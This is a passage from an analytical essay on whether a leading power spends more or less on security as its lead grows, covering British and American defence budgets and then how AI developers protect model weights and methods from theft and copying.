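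The unipole has several reasons to stop a hostile government from getting nuclear weapons. The weapons would protect that government almost permanently and might set off a regional arms race. Monteiro argues that the unipole would then have to spend more or accept a smaller lead. The unipole may attack before the weapons are ready, but the attack gives other weak states a stronger reason to arm.

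How often this happens depends on the unipole's strategy. Under what Monteiro calls defensive dominance, the unipole tries to keep borders, alliances and the distribution of power as they are. Under offensive dominance, it tries to change them in its favour. Even the defensive strategy can alarm a weak state, because nothing forces the unipole to stay restrained. If the unipole withdraws completely from other regions, weak states have less reason to arm against it, though they may fight one another more. A partial withdrawal doesn't have the same effect, since a unipole with forces in one region still looks dangerous to weak states elsewhere.

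North Korea's behaviour fits this argument fairly well. Monteiro describes American strategy in the 1990s as defensive, and during those years North Korea avoided openly crossing the nuclear threshold. In 2003, two weeks after Baghdad fell, it told American officials that it had nuclear weapons. But its programme had begun in the 1960s, and Libya responded to American pressure by giving up its own programme in December 2003. Monteiro also expected the United States to use force against Iran's nuclear programme if necessary, and in June 2025 American aircraft bombed Iranian nuclear sites.

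Monteiro's figures show great powers spending far more of their time at war under unipolarity, but the evidence is thin. Great powers spent 18% of their years at war from 1816 to 1945, when there were several of them, and 16% during the Cold War. The United States, the only great power between 1990 and 2011, was at war for 59% of that period. That is 13 years out of 22 for a single country, and 11 of the 13 run from 2001 to 2011. The September 11 attacks may explain those 11 years better than unipolarity does. Monteiro considers the unipolar period too short for a systematic test.

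### Cheap weapons and expensive defences

A weak state or armed group can force a leader to spend without coming close to matching it. From late 2023 the Houthi movement in Yemen attacked ships in the Red Sea with drones and missiles, and American destroyers shot down many of these weapons with interceptors that cost around $2 million each. If a $20,000 drone would have a 1% chance of crippling a $2 billion destroyer if nobody stopped it, the expected loss would be $20 million, so firing a $2 million interceptor would be sensible even though it costs 100 times as much as the drone.

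A bigger lead over other great powers doesn't improve that ratio, which depends on the prices of the two weapons. It may even raise the total cost of defence, because a leader with ships and bases around the world gives its enemies more targets. Better technology can help if it makes defence cheaper. A leader can also attack the launch sites or keep its ships away, though keeping them away sacrifices some of the benefits of its lead.

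Small nuclear arsenals create a similar problem. The United States keeps 44 interceptors in Alaska and California, mainly in case North Korea launches a few long-range missiles. Even if China and Russia disarmed, the United States would still need some defence of this kind or have to rely entirely on the threat of retaliation.

A leader has to spend at least enough to cover these costs, but they may be small. Stopping 1,000 of the drones in the example with one interceptor each would cost $2 billion, about 0.2% of American military spending in 2025. Long ground wars against weak opponents cost far more, and a leader usually has some choice about whether to fight them.

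### What balancing implies for the leader's spending

The table uses Fiammenghi's rough thresholds to compare the main accounts of balancing. Only his theory includes both thresholds, so the other rows show what each argument implies for a leader of that size.

| Account | Below a third of capabilities | From a third to 45% | Above 45% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waltz | Extra spending buys safety | Extra spending provokes opposition, so a prudent leader stops | Opposition continues, and spending stays high unless the leader gives up some power |
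| Walt | Depends on how threatening the leader seems | A threatening leader needs much more than a restrained one | The same, though a very large lead may itself seem threatening |
| Levy and Thompson | Few coalitions form, so little extra spending | High for a land power, lower for a sea power | For a sea power, coalitions become rarer and spending can fall |
| Fiammenghi and Wohlforth | Rises as the state seeks safety | Highest, because rivals resist | Can fall, because rivals give way |
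| Monteiro | Not covered | Not covered | Depends on strategy, and stays high under dominance |

Wohlforth's argument seems to allow the leader the largest savings, but the leader's share of capabilities depends partly on its own spending, so cuts can reduce it. Suppose the other states have combined capabilities of 55. The leader then needs 45 to hold 45% of the total. If it has 60, it can cut by a quarter and still be too strong for a coalition to balance against successfully. If it cuts by half, to 30, its share falls to 35%, and a coalition against it might succeed.

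In this example, the leader always needs about 0.8 times what the others have. That amount falls when they grow weaker but stays the same when only the leader grows stronger. The Soviet collapse should therefore have allowed large American cuts. If America's lead had come only from its own growth, its burden would have fallen, but it would have needed to spend the same amount.

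## What Britain and the United States spent when their leads were large

Britain after 1815 and the United States after 1945 came closer than any other modern states to a large and lasting lead. Both cut spending deeply at the end of a great war and later raised it in years when their lead had barely changed. The table separates absolute spending, burden and share of world military spending because the three often moved differently.

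| Period | Absolute spending | Burden (share of GDP) | Share of world spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| Britain, 1814–20 (navy) | Down about 70% | – | – |
| Britain, 1907–14 (navy) | Up about 65% | – | – |
| United States, 1945–48 | Down about 90% | Over a third to about 3.5% | – |
| United States, 1985–2000 | Down 33% | 6.2% to 2.9% | 35–45% from the early 1990s |
| United States, 2001–10 | Up about 80% | About 3% to 4.7% | 35–45% |
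| United States, 2010–15 | Down 23% | 4.7% to 3.3% | 35–45% |
| United States, 2016–25 | Up 11% | 3.4% to 3.1% | 33% in 2025 |
| China, 2016–25 | Up 62% | 1.7% in both years | 12% in 2025 |

The first three rows are in cash terms, and the others allow for inflation. The burden for 1985–2000 runs from 1986 to 2001.

### The British navy after 1815

Britain ended the Napoleonic Wars with by far the largest navy in the world and quickly stopped paying for most of it. Parliament funded about 140,000 sailors and marines in 1813 but 19,000 in 1817. Naval spending fell from around £20 million a year to around £6 million by 1820 and stayed low for three decades. EBSCO, a publisher of reference works, says Britain grew complacent after Nelson's victory at Trafalgar, relying on its past supremacy and expanding the fleet only a little.

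Britain after 1815 is probably the best historical example of a leader spending less on security because its lead was large. But Britain would have cut its forces even with a smaller lead, because the Napoleonic Wars were over and the government owed about twice the country's annual income. Parliament abolished the income tax in 1816 against the government's wishes. The lead better explains why spending stayed low for so long afterwards. Britain had a large stock of warships left from the war, and no other country built a fleet that could match it.

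In 1859 France launched *Gloire*, the first ocean-going ironclad, which made Britain's stock of wooden battleships much less valuable. Britain launched the larger *Warrior* a year later. It spent roughly twice as much on its navy in the early 1860s as it had in the 1830s, but the Crimean War had already pushed spending up, so *Gloire* accounts for only part of the increase.

### The two-power standard

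In 1889 Parliament passed the Naval Defence Act, which provided £21.5 million for 70 warships and made the two-power standard official policy. This standard required the British fleet to equal the next two strongest fleets combined. In 1893 a speaker in the House of Commons called it the country's "minimum standard of security", according to Hansard, the official record of parliamentary debates. He named France and Russia as the two rivals.

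If the rivals' fleets have strengths R1 and R2, with R1 the larger, Britain needs a fleet of

B = R1 + R2

Suppose the two rival navies have strengths of 180 and 100, so Britain needs 280. If the stronger rival adds 20, Britain must add 20. If the weaker rival loses its fleet and the next strongest navy has 70, Britain can cut 30. The formula does not include Britain's wealth, so economic growth would make the fleet easier to afford without changing its required size. The government chose the lead it wanted and then paid whatever it cost, which reverses the usual question of how a lead affects spending.

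Ministers checked the programme against what other countries were building. In Hansard's *British and Foreign Navies*, Lord George Hamilton, the minister in charge of the navy, told an admiral that foreign plans had not changed his calculations. He still expected the navy to equal any two others combined by 1894.

The rule can't fully explain the act, because Britain seems to have met the standard already. Hansard records a critic in May 1889 reading out figures that Hamilton had given the year before. In March 1887 Britain had 171,000 tons of armoured ships and France had 119,000. Hamilton expected that by April 1890 Britain would have 311,000 tons, France 184,000, Italy 100,000 and Russia 73,000. Britain would then have 27,000 tons more than France and Italy combined, and its tonnage would have grown from 1.4 times France's to 1.7 times. Parliament therefore approved a large increase while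 Britain's lead was widening.

Tonnage is a crude measure of naval strength, since it leaves out the ships' age, speed and guns. Britain also had to protect trade worldwide, while a rival could concentrate its fleet close to home. A committee of admirals studied the navy's 1888 exercises and judged the fleet too weak to blockade an enemy's ports.

Members of Parliament gave several other reasons for spending more. One supporter, in Hansard's *Naval Defence Bill (No. 186)*, called the cost insurance for £680 million of imports and exports and £100 million worth of ships. Spread over five years, the £21.5 million was about 0.6% of that trade each year. He also hoped the programme would show other countries "how impossible it is to compete with us", the same motive Gowa and Ramsay attribute to the United States a century later. We cannot tell from the vote whether Parliament was persuaded by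 these wider interests or by the wish to discourage challengers.

Opponents saw no threat that justified the money. One amendment recorded in Hansard cited the government's own recent description of its relations with foreign powers as peaceful. Another critic predicted that France and Russia would ally and build against Britain, and thought it was always a mistake to base British estimates on other countries' ships (Hansard, 6 May 1889). France and Russia did become allies by 1894, and according to EBSCO, both increased naval spending as Britain did. But they allied mainly because both feared Germany, so the alliance is weak evidence that British spending provoked them.

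### The German naval challenge

British naval spending fell from about £37 million in the 1904–05 budget to about £31 million in the 1907–08 budget, even though Germany had passed laws in 1898 and 1900 to build a large battle fleet. Between those two budgets, Japan destroyed most of Russia's navy, which removed one of the two fleets Britain measured itself against.

This episode is useful because Britain's lead grew without Britain fighting a war, and its spending fell as the two-power standard implied. Spending also fell because the navy had begun scrapping old ships and because the Liberal government that took office in December 1905 wanted to spend less on arms. The first cut came in the 1905–06 budget, which ministers prepared before Russia's final defeat at Tsushima, although Russia had already lost its Pacific fleet.

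Britain also had fewer likely enemies. It allied with Japan in 1902 and settled its colonial disputes with France in 1904 and with Russia in 1907. These agreements let Britain bring battleships home from distant waters, so it became safer in ways that a comparison of fleets would not show.

Spending then rose to over £50 million in the budget for 1914–15. HMS *Dreadnought*, which Britain completed in 1906, had made every older battleship obsolete, including Britain's own, so Germany could now compete without first matching decades of British building. In 1909 British politicians feared that Germany was secretly speeding up its programme, and Britain ordered eight of the new battleships that year instead of four. Germany was actually building more slowly than they feared, much as the later "missile gap" turned out to be imaginary.

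In 1912 Winston Churchill, who was in charge of the navy, announced a new target of 60% more dreadnoughts than Germany. Britain's spending rose before 1914 as Germany was catching up, and there was no major war to explain the increase. This supports the prediction that a leader spends more as its lead shrinks. But all of Britain's armed forces together still cost only around 3% of national income, so the naval race did not come close to overstretching the economy.

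### The United States between the wars and after 1945

The United States had a huge economic lead long before it had a large military. In 1929 its economy was roughly three times the size of any other country's. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Trends in U.S. Military Spending* puts its defence spending that year at less than 1% of GDP. In 2009, when its economy was only 1.6 times the size of China's after adjusting for price differences between the two countries, it spent more than 4.5%. A large economic lead does not produce high military spending by itself.

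In 1945 the United States also led in military power and was the only country with the atomic bomb. Its defence spending fell from about $83 billion in the 1945 budget year to about $9 billion in 1948, and its armed forces shrank from 12 million people to about 1.5 million. As with Britain after 1815, its lead was greatest when the end of a major war gave it the most obvious reason to demobilise.

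The American lead narrowed in August 1949, when the Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb. Officials proposed a large military buildup the following April, but President Harry Truman did not commit to funding it. North Korea invaded South Korea in June 1950, and by 1952 American military spending had reached 15% of GDP. Much of the money went to nuclear weapons and forces in Europe rather than to the fighting in Korea. The war seems to have convinced Americans of the Soviet threat that officials had already described.

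### How far American spending fell after 1991

According to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Budget for FY2001*, US defense budget authority, the amount that Congress allows the government to commit, fell by 33% after inflation between 1985 and 2000. Funding for new weapons fell by 60%. These declines contradict a literal reading of *Gulliver Untied*, which treats the American decision "to maintain its level of military spending" as a puzzle.

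Two think tanks that usually disagree about defence both report that American defence spending fell. *Budget Priorities May Have Serious Defense Consequences* (Spring and Barry, 1998), written for the conservative Heritage Foundation, puts the fall in actual spending at 26% between 1990 and 1997. *A Historical Perspective on Defense Budgets*, from the liberal Center for American Progress, counts 11 consecutive years of decline between 1987 and 1998. The cuts therefore began while the Soviet Union still existed, at a time when its relations with the United States were improving and the American government had large budget deficits to reduce.

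The Center for American Progress reports that US defense spending fell by 27% after the Korean War and 29% after Vietnam. Those cuts were almost as large as the one around the end of the Cold War, even though the Soviet Union was still in place after both wars.

American spending looks steadier when compared with the whole Cold War rather than with 1985, the peak of President Ronald Reagan's buildup. The Congressional Research Service found that real spending in 2000 was still almost equal to the Cold War's peacetime average. The cuts after 1985 had only returned spending to about what the United States normally spent when it faced a rival superpower.

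Whether the United States relaxed its military effort depends on which of the other measures is used. Its burden fell by more than half, to the lowest level since before the Second World War. Brookings' *Defense Budgets and American Power* traces the decline from the 1960s, when the burden was typically 8% to 9% of GDP, through the 1980s, when it reached 6%, to the end of the 1990s, when it was around 3%. But other major powers cut their budgets faster, so the United States kept a very large share of world military spending even as its own budget shrank.

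The government also protected some parts of the budget more than others. Total budget authority fell by about 18% after inflation between 1992 and 1998, based on Congressional Research Service figures. If the same inflation adjustment applies to each part, money for buying weapons fell by 36% and money for research and development by only 11%. These cuts are consistent with a leader trying to preserve its technical advantage while relying on its existing weapons, but the military had also bought a great deal of new equipment in the 1980s and did not need to replace it yet.

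Gowa and Ramsay's puzzle is therefore smaller than their wording suggests. They need to explain why spending stopped falling at roughly its Cold War average after the United States lost its only superpower rival. Either deterring challengers or America's commitments to its allies could explain this, and the budget figures fit both explanations.

### Two wars and a budget law

American military spending rose by about 80% after inflation between 2001 and 2010. The increase followed the September 11 attacks and the wars in Afghanistan and Iraq, though the attacks had not changed the American lead over its rivals.

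American spending then fell while China was rearming. *Avoiding a Strategy of Bluff* (Brands and Edelman, 2017) reports a drop from $768 billion in 2010 to $595 billion in 2015, after inflation. From 1995 to 2015, Chinese spending rose from $26 billion to $215 billion. If American budgets had responded to the shrinking lead over China, as British naval budgets responded to the growth of Germany's fleet before 1914, they should have gone up.

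Brands and Edelman blame the cuts in American defence spending on the end of two frustrating wars, the recession, earlier deficits and President Barack Obama's domestic priorities. The Budget Control Act of 2011 then deepened the cuts. Defence took about half of the law's reductions, although it made up less than a fifth of the federal budget. Brands and Edelman want the United States to spend more, and they describe American strategy as close to insolvent because its commitments had outgrown its forces. A reader can doubt that judgement and still accept their account of the budget, in which most of the pressure to cut came from inside the country.

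### American and Chinese spending in 2025

SIPRI reports that the American share of world military spending has declined steadily since 2020 and fell by 4.3 percentage points in 2025. American spending dropped that year, mainly because of the cut in military aid, while the rest of the world spent 9.2% more. At 33%, the American share is now below the 35% to 45% that Brands and Edelman give for the years since the early 1990s.

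The American lead can also be measured by Britain's old rule, which compared the leader with the next two powers combined. China and Russia, the next two largest spenders, spent an estimated $526 billion between them in 2025, and the United States spent 81% more than that. Adjusting for lower prices in China and Russia would shrink the margin, but the United States also has allies. NATO members, including the United States, account for 55% of the world total.

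China's spending has risen for 31 years in a row, the longest such run in SIPRI's records. It kept rising while American budgets fell in the 1990s, rose after 2001 and fell again after 2010, so it doesn't seem to follow American spending closely.

The United States may soon spend much more. The White House asked for $1.5 trillion for defence in 2027, 44% more than the $1 trillion it says was enacted for 2026. If the government spent it all in one year, it would be nearly 5% of the country's 2025 GDP. The same proposal would cut most non-defence programmes that Congress funds each year, according to the Congressional Research Service's *President's FY2027 Budget Request in Historical Context* (2026). A large increase now would fit the idea that a leader spends more when rivals are catching up. But a request is only evidence of what the president wants, and this one also includes money for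 rebuilding the arms industry and for the Golden Dome missile-defence programme.

### Evidence from larger groups of countries

Statistical studies can cover many more countries, though few of them are leaders. William Nordhaus, John Oneal and Bruce Russett studied 165 countries between 1950 and 2000 in *The Effects of the International Security Environment on National Military Expenditures* (2012). They used factors such as distance, relative power, trade and democracy to estimate how likely each pair of countries was to have a fatal military dispute. They combined these estimates into a yearly measure of the threat each country faced and compared it with military spending, allowing for economic output, actual conflicts, and the spending of rivals and friends.

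A rise of one percentage point in the chance of a deadly dispute was associated with about 3% more military spending. At that rate, a fall of about 13 points would explain the whole American cut between 1985 and 2000. This is good evidence that governments respond to danger from abroad, but weaker evidence about the effect of a lead, because relative power is only one of several components of the threat measure. The estimate is also an average across all the countries, most of which have no allies to defend on other continents.

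In *Military Expenditures and Economic Growth* (2001), a study for the research organisation RAND, Castillo, Lowell and colleagues asked whether fast-growing great powers spend more on their militaries. They examined France, Germany, Japan, Russia and the United States from 1870 to 1939. They left out Britain because it had industrialised much earlier.

The study found no consistent link between economic growth and military spending, even when it allowed several years for the effect to appear. The number of soldiers in rival armies didn't predict spending consistently either. The best predictor of a country's military spending in any year was what it had spent the year before. In peacetime before 1914, the share of output that France, Germany and the United States spent on the military did not rise sharply, while Japan's share more than doubled. The study estimated only whether each relationship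 was positive or negative, not how large it was.

Castillo and colleagues then divided the history into 15 episodes, three for each country, and looked for the motives behind higher spending. They judged that fear of foreign threats helped drive spending in 12 episodes. Their summary lists ambition in nine, and a government's need to win support at home in two. They found ambition without fear in France, Russia and the United States between 1870 and 1890, and these cases fit more closely with the idea that interests grow with power. These findings are the researchers' interpretations, and fear and ambition are hard to tell apart when a government describes every new weapon as defensive.

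In *Military Spending and War*, Benmelech and Monteiro (2025) ask the reverse question, whether spending makes a country safer. (Joao Monteiro is an economist, not the political scientist who wrote *Unrest Assured*.) They compare each of 161 countries with itself at different times over 75 years, allowing for worldwide trends and recent conflict. The paper has not been peer reviewed.

A 12% increase in spending, about the average yearly change up or down, had no measurable effect on the risk of conflict in the next few years. Ten years later, it was associated with a 2% lower risk. Since countries in the data were in conflict 26% of the time, this is a drop of only about half a percentage point. The risk fell by 3.6% for democracies and rose by 0.84% for autocracies. Countries that expect a war tend to arm beforehand, which makes spending look more dangerous than it is, so Benmelech and Monteiro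 think the true reduction may be larger.

Nearly all of the reduction came from civil wars, and the analysis of individual countries showed no clear effect on wars between states. In the analysis of pairs of countries, an 11% rise in a pair's combined spending was associated with a 5.3% lower risk of conflict ten years later. That result is based on only 61 conflicts, including indirect ones, such as one state arming the other's enemies. There was no significant effect on direct conflicts alone.

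If the small average effect also held for a leading state, the leader could cut its budget without much increasing its risk of war. But a unipole's spending might matter more than an average country's. The study also measures conflict rather than competition, so it can't detect a potential rival that decided not to build a navy.

### What a few leading states can show

Britain disarmed quickly after 1815, as did the United States after 1945, so a larger lead does not always raise spending. Nor is a large lead enough to keep spending down, since American spending rose by about 80% after 2001. But two countries can't show how much spending changes, on average, when a lead grows by a given amount.

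The most serious problem is that states often become leaders by winning a conflict, and peace lowers spending whether or not the winner is far ahead. Britain in 1815 and the United States in 1945 gained their largest leads at the end of a world war, and the American lead after 1991 came at the end of the Cold War. Nobody can observe the same state gaining the same lead without the victory. Russia's naval losses in 1904 and 1905 come closest to such a test, but Britain also changed governments and grew friendlier with France around that time, so the effects on its spending are hard to separate.

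Alliances cause a similar problem because they change how many rivals a leader has to prepare for and create costly commitments. Domestic politics affected the budget in almost every episode, from the abolition of the income tax in 1816 to the Budget Control Act in 2011. Economic growth by itself also lowers the burden of security spending.

Budgets also change slowly from year to year, so 30 years of American budgets after 1991 contain far less information than 30 separate decisions would. A researcher could control for war, alliances, domestic politics and growth in a large sample of leading states, but there are fewer clear cases of a state far ahead of all its rivals than there are factors to control for.

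## AI developers: protecting a lead from theft and copying

A rival may only have to copy some files to catch up with a leading AI developer, whereas it would have to build its own ships to overtake a leading navy. Protective security therefore matters more to an AI developer's lead than it did to Britain's or America's, and it should be worth more as the lead grows.

### What a developer has to protect

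The main target is the model weights. RAND (2024), in *Securing AI Model Weights*, points out that the weights are the product of everything a developer spends on chips, data and research. Training reportedly cost $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. A thief who has the weights needs only the model's architecture (its basic structure) and the chips to run it. RAND put the running cost at less than half a cent for about 750 words.

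Developers also have algorithmic secrets, the unpublished methods that make training cheaper or models better. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in his 2024 essay Situational Awareness that stealing these could be worth as much to China as having a computing cluster ten or more times larger. That figure depends on his forecast of how fast methods will improve, but he is probably right that methods are harder to guard than weights. If a model's weights take up two terabytes and its servers can send out only one megabyte per second, copying the weights would take 23 days, which gives security staff time to notice. An engineer could explain a new training method in a single conversation.

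A rival can also copy a model's abilities without breaking in, by training its own model on the first model's answers, which is called distillation. In January 2025 OpenAI said it had seen evidence that the Chinese company DeepSeek had done this with OpenAI's models. RAND lists distillation among 38 ways to steal a model, though most of the experts it consulted were very unsure how well such AI-specific methods would work. The rival still needs its own chips and engineers, so distillation probably shortens a lead more often than it ends one.

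Outputs are the hardest asset to protect because the developer sells them. The developer can limit how many questions each customer asks or keep its best model for internal use, but either choice reduces the revenue that pays for the next model.

### RAND's five security levels

RAND interviewed 32 experts and defined five security levels (SL1 to SL5) by the attackers each should be able to stop. Each level includes the measures of the levels below it.

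| Level | Attackers it should stop | Examples of measures |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Multi-factor login, records of who has had access |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making untargeted or moderate efforts | Weights only on servers, guarded data centres, outside reviews |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Very few people with access to the weights, checks for disloyal staff, limits on queries |
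| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state hacking groups | Isolated storage, hardware that limits how fast data can leave |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | Purpose-built sites and hardware |

SL4 and SL5 differ partly in how much priority the attacker gives the target. The most capable states can run SL4-type operations more than 100 times a year, but they save their largest efforts for a few targets. A developer that pulls further ahead may become one of those targets, so it may need SL5 even if no attacker has become more skilled.

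Jeffrey Ladish, who had worked on security at Anthropic, guessed in *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights* (2024) that reaching SL5 might take about a third of an AI company's total budget. He stressed that this was not a careful estimate. He also cited RAND's suggestion that some of the necessary research could take five years.

More money can't remove all of the delay in improving security. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026), drafted with AI developers and government partners, starts with the requirements that take longest, such as constructing buildings and buying hardware. Its drafters think developers have to begin now to keep SL5 possible by 2028 or 2029. American developers lead Chinese ones by perhaps six to nine months, so a developer that waited for a large lead before starting could lose it before the building was finished.

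### How well developers protect their models

In February 2024 Ladish guessed that most leading developers were between SL2 and SL3. A speaker in *Security*, a later talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, thought most were finishing SL2 and moving firmly into SL3, with a few perhaps starting on SL4. Both estimates are informed guesses, not audits, and the FAR.AI speaker noted that companies don't publish their level.

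Developers' documents describe security measures more than their results. OpenAI's *Security on the Path to AGI* (2025) reports that the company raised its maximum reward for finding a security flaw from $20,000 to $100,000 and had an outside firm, SpecterOps, simulate attacks on its systems. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people.) OpenAI expects its adversaries to become "more tenacious, numerous and persistent" as AGI gets closer. Anthropic introduced stricter protection for a new model in May 2025, including limits on how fast data could leave its systems, but did not claim that this would stop the most capable states.

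*AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, July 2026) drew on more than 20 industry leaders, officials and experts and concluded that the field still lacked systematic security practices. Several of the report's contributors work for Irregular, a company that sells security testing to AI developers and could profit from the recommendations. RAND had independent reviewers check for this. The report ranks next steps and does not grade individual companies, but its conclusion is consistent with the guesses that no leading developer is close to SL5. A top developer can probably stop most criminals but not a great power that makes stealing from it a priority.

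### How theft shortens a lead

Suppose a developer leads by L months, a theft would cut the lead to r months, and the chance of theft is q. The effective lead, the lead it can expect after allowing for theft, is

(1 − q)L + qr

Cutting q by 0.1 adds 0.1 × (L − r) months. With r = 1, that is 0.2 months for a developer three months ahead and 1.1 months, more than five times as much, for one 12 months ahead.

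The rival's gain from theft grows in the same way, from two months to 11, so the rival will probably try harder to steal. The last column assumes that the chance of theft rises by five percentage points for every month of lead.

| Lead (L) | Gain from cutting q by 0.1 | Effective lead if q stays at 15% | Effective lead if q rises with L |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.2 | 2.7 | 2.7 |
| 6 | 0.5 | 5.3 | 4.5 |
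| 12 | 1.1 | 10.4 | 5.4 |
| 15 | 1.4 | 12.9 | 4.5 |

If theft becomes more likely this quickly, a developer that extends its lead from 12 months to 15 shortens its effective lead. It would do better to spend the money on protection instead. The five points are an assumption, because nobody has measured how fast q rises.

Strict security can also slow research. Suppose it slows the leader by 10%, or about 1.2 months over a year, and that a rival who steals the leader's work ends up one month behind. A developer 12 months ahead with a 30% chance of theft has an expected lead of 8.7 months, and strict security increases that lead if it cuts the chance of theft to about 21% or less. A developer three months ahead has an expected lead of 2.4 months, which strict security would reduce to 1.8 months even if it prevented all theft. Strict security therefore makes more sense for a developer with a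 long lead, while one in a close race may rationally refuse it.

### What atomic espionage did to the American lead

The atomic bomb is the best-known case of a rival stealing a leader's technology. Aschenbrenner recounts that the physicist Leo Szilard urged his colleagues in 1939 and 1940 to stop publishing research on nuclear fission, and that most of them refused because secrecy went against their habits as scientists. They agreed in time to withhold Enrico Fermi's finding that graphite would work in a reactor. German physicists rejected graphite after testing impure samples and relied on heavy water, which was scarce.

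American secrecy worked less well against the Soviet Union. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at Los Alamos, gave Soviet intelligence a detailed description of the plutonium bomb, and the first Soviet bomb was close to a copy. The Soviet test in August 1949 came 49 months after the first American one. Historians commonly estimate that espionage saved the Soviets one to two years. If so, the American lead would have been 61 to 73 months without espionage, which shortened it by between a fifth and a third.

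Stealing the bomb design removed only part of the American lead because the Soviet Union still had to find uranium, build reactors and produce plutonium. Algorithmic secrets resemble the design, since a thief still has to train a model. Stolen weights are closer to the finished bomb, and Aschenbrenner compares stealing them to the Nazis getting an exact duplicate of every bomb made at Los Alamos. But a thief needs many chips to do much with a powerful model, so r, the lead that remains after a theft, depends partly on how many chips the rival has.

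A leader may also not know it has lost ground. In the summer of 1949, the CIA thought the most likely date for a Soviet bomb was the middle of 1953. According to RAND, intrusions by the most advanced hacking groups usually go undiscovered for years. A developer or government that doesn't know about a theft will overestimate its lead and may relax when it should not.

### When protection is worth buying

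Majumdar and Chavan (2026), in *Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security*, ask how much a defender should spend against an attacker who adapts. In a Stackelberg model one side moves first and the other responds after seeing the move. Here the defender pays for finding flaws in its own system and for repairing the system after a break-in. The attacker then decides how hard to search for a flaw. It gives up if

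m × μ ≥ v·s/c

The defender finds flaws at rate m and repairs break-ins at rate μ. The attacker gains v per unit of time it has access. Each unit of effort costs the attacker c and lets it find flaws at rate s. For the defender, finding flaws and repairing break-ins quickly are partial substitutes, because an attacker has less reason to break in if it will soon lose access.

A defender is sometimes better off tolerating some attacks than stopping them all. In Majumdar and Chavan's main numerical example, m and μ both start at 1, v is 4, s and c are 1, and the defender loses 8 for each unit of time that an attacker has access. If the defender can raise only m, its best choice depends on the cost of each extra unit. At a cost of 2 or more, the defender adds nothing and accepts a 50% chance of a break-in. At a cost between 1 and 2, it buys some protection, but attacks continue. At a cost of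 1 or less, it raises m to 4 and the attacker gives up.

A growing lead would raise the attacker's gain and probably the defender's loss. The table uses their formulas with a cost of 1.5 per unit.

| Case | Defender's added spending | Chance of a break-in |
|---|---|---|
| Starting values | 1.2 | 33% |
| Attacker's gain and defender's loss both double | 3.8 | 33% |
| Only the attacker's gain doubles | 0 | 65% |

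When the defender's stake and the attacker's gain both double, the defender spends more than three times as much but is no less likely to suffer a break-in. Rising security spending is therefore poor evidence that a leader has become safer. When only the attacker's gain doubles, extra protection is no longer worth its price, so the defender stops buying any.

Majumdar and Chavan's model fits weight theft imperfectly because it describes attacks on AI systems in use, where the defender can repair a flaw and shut the attacker out. A developer can't take back copied weights. The closest equivalent to repair is releasing a better AI model, which makes the stolen one less valuable, so spending on racing could partly replace spending on protection. Majumdar and Chavan also chose their numbers for illustration rather than estimating them from real attacks.

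### Why a company may protect too little

The last row of that table may describe a company that has less to lose from theft than its government does. If China stole an American developer's weights, the developer would lose some sales, but much of the harm could fall on the United States because a military rival would be catching up. A longer lead could then increase China's gain and America's loss from theft much more than the company's own loss.

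Suppose a theft would cost the company $20 billion and the rest of the country $80 billion, and a security programme would cut the chance of theft by ten percentage points for $5 billion. The programme would save the company an expected $2 billion, so the company would not fund it alone. The expected saving for the country as a whole is $10 billion, so the government would have good reason to pay the remaining $3 billion or require the programme by law.

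Competition among American companies discourages spending on security. Aschenbrenner argues that security measures that slow research by 10% could hurt a company that adopts them alone, but would benefit the country if every company adopted them. A company one month ahead of its nearest American competitor would lose its lead within a year if it alone slowed down by 10%, even though the United States would still be months ahead of China. Ladish similarly thinks that companies' own incentives will get them to SL3 and perhaps SL4, but not to SL5.

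Gekker and colleagues recommend that governments invest in protection that companies can't justify commercially, and the experts they consulted ranked a national strategy to deter theft and sabotage of AI as the top priority. *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), from the research organisation Forethought, suggests that the government could instead set strict standards and leave companies to meet them. Forethought thinks companies might do so because they stand to make so much money from AI.

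### The adversarial discount

Protection can also make an attacker try harder. *The Adversarial Discount* (Bono, 2026) models attackers and defenders who both invest in AI. In the model, an attacker's AI makes its attacks stronger whatever the defender does, and also helps it get around existing defences. The second benefit depends on there being defences to get around, so the defender's investment can raise the return on the attacker's investment.

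The numbers below are calculated with Bono's formula, assuming that an attacker who invests in AI becomes 20% stronger and halves the effect of the defender's investment.

| Defender's investment | Chance of a break-in without the attacker's AI | Chance with it | Attacker's gain from AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50.0% | 54.5% | 4.5 points |
| 2 | 25.0% | 37.5% | 12.5 points |
| 10 | 8.3% | 16.7% | 8.3 points |
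| 40 | 2.4% | 5.4% | 3.0 points |

The attacker has the most to gain from AI when defences are moderate. Defence still works, because the chance of a break-in falls in every row whether or not the attacker invests. But a developer that only partly improves its security may face more determined attacks than one that does very little, just as the challenger in the earlier deterrence example spent the most against a partly armed leader.

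How long this lasts depends on how easily the attacker can wear down defences. If wearing them down is hard, the attacker gives up once the defender has invested a moderate amount, but if it is easy, both sides keep spending heavily. States seeking a very valuable target may not give up. Bono expects them to abandon complex operations that a well-informed defender would detect and switch to simpler ones.

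Bono's main remedy is for defenders to use what they learn from an attack on one system to protect the others. In his benchmark case, a fixed security team has to watch every system. If nothing the team learns from one system helps with another, attackers' relative advantage is ten times as large against ten systems as against one. If half of what it learns carries over, the advantage is 1.8 times as large, and if all of it does, the advantage is the same as against one system.

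Companies could also learn from attacks on one another, but Bono argues that they will share too little, because the company that shares bears the burden while all of them benefit. OpenAI reports sharing what it learns about attackers with other developers, and Gekker and colleagues' experts ranked such sharing second in importance. Bono also argues that companies may spend too much on their own defences if the main effect is to divert attackers to other companies, though he doesn't formally prove either claim. This possible overspending is a reason for caution about the claim that companies protect themselves too little. That claim is most likely to be true of the leading company, because a state that wants the leader's weights won't settle for a weaker company's.

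### Whether better protection speeds up the race

Forethought argues that the further the United States is ahead of China, the less reason it has to race. Better security lets the US government rely more on its lead, because it has less reason to worry that China will steal the model weights. Forethought concludes that this "probably reduces racing". Aschenbrenner similarly argues that a lead of one to two years would leave reasonable time for safety, while a lead of one to two months would leave none.

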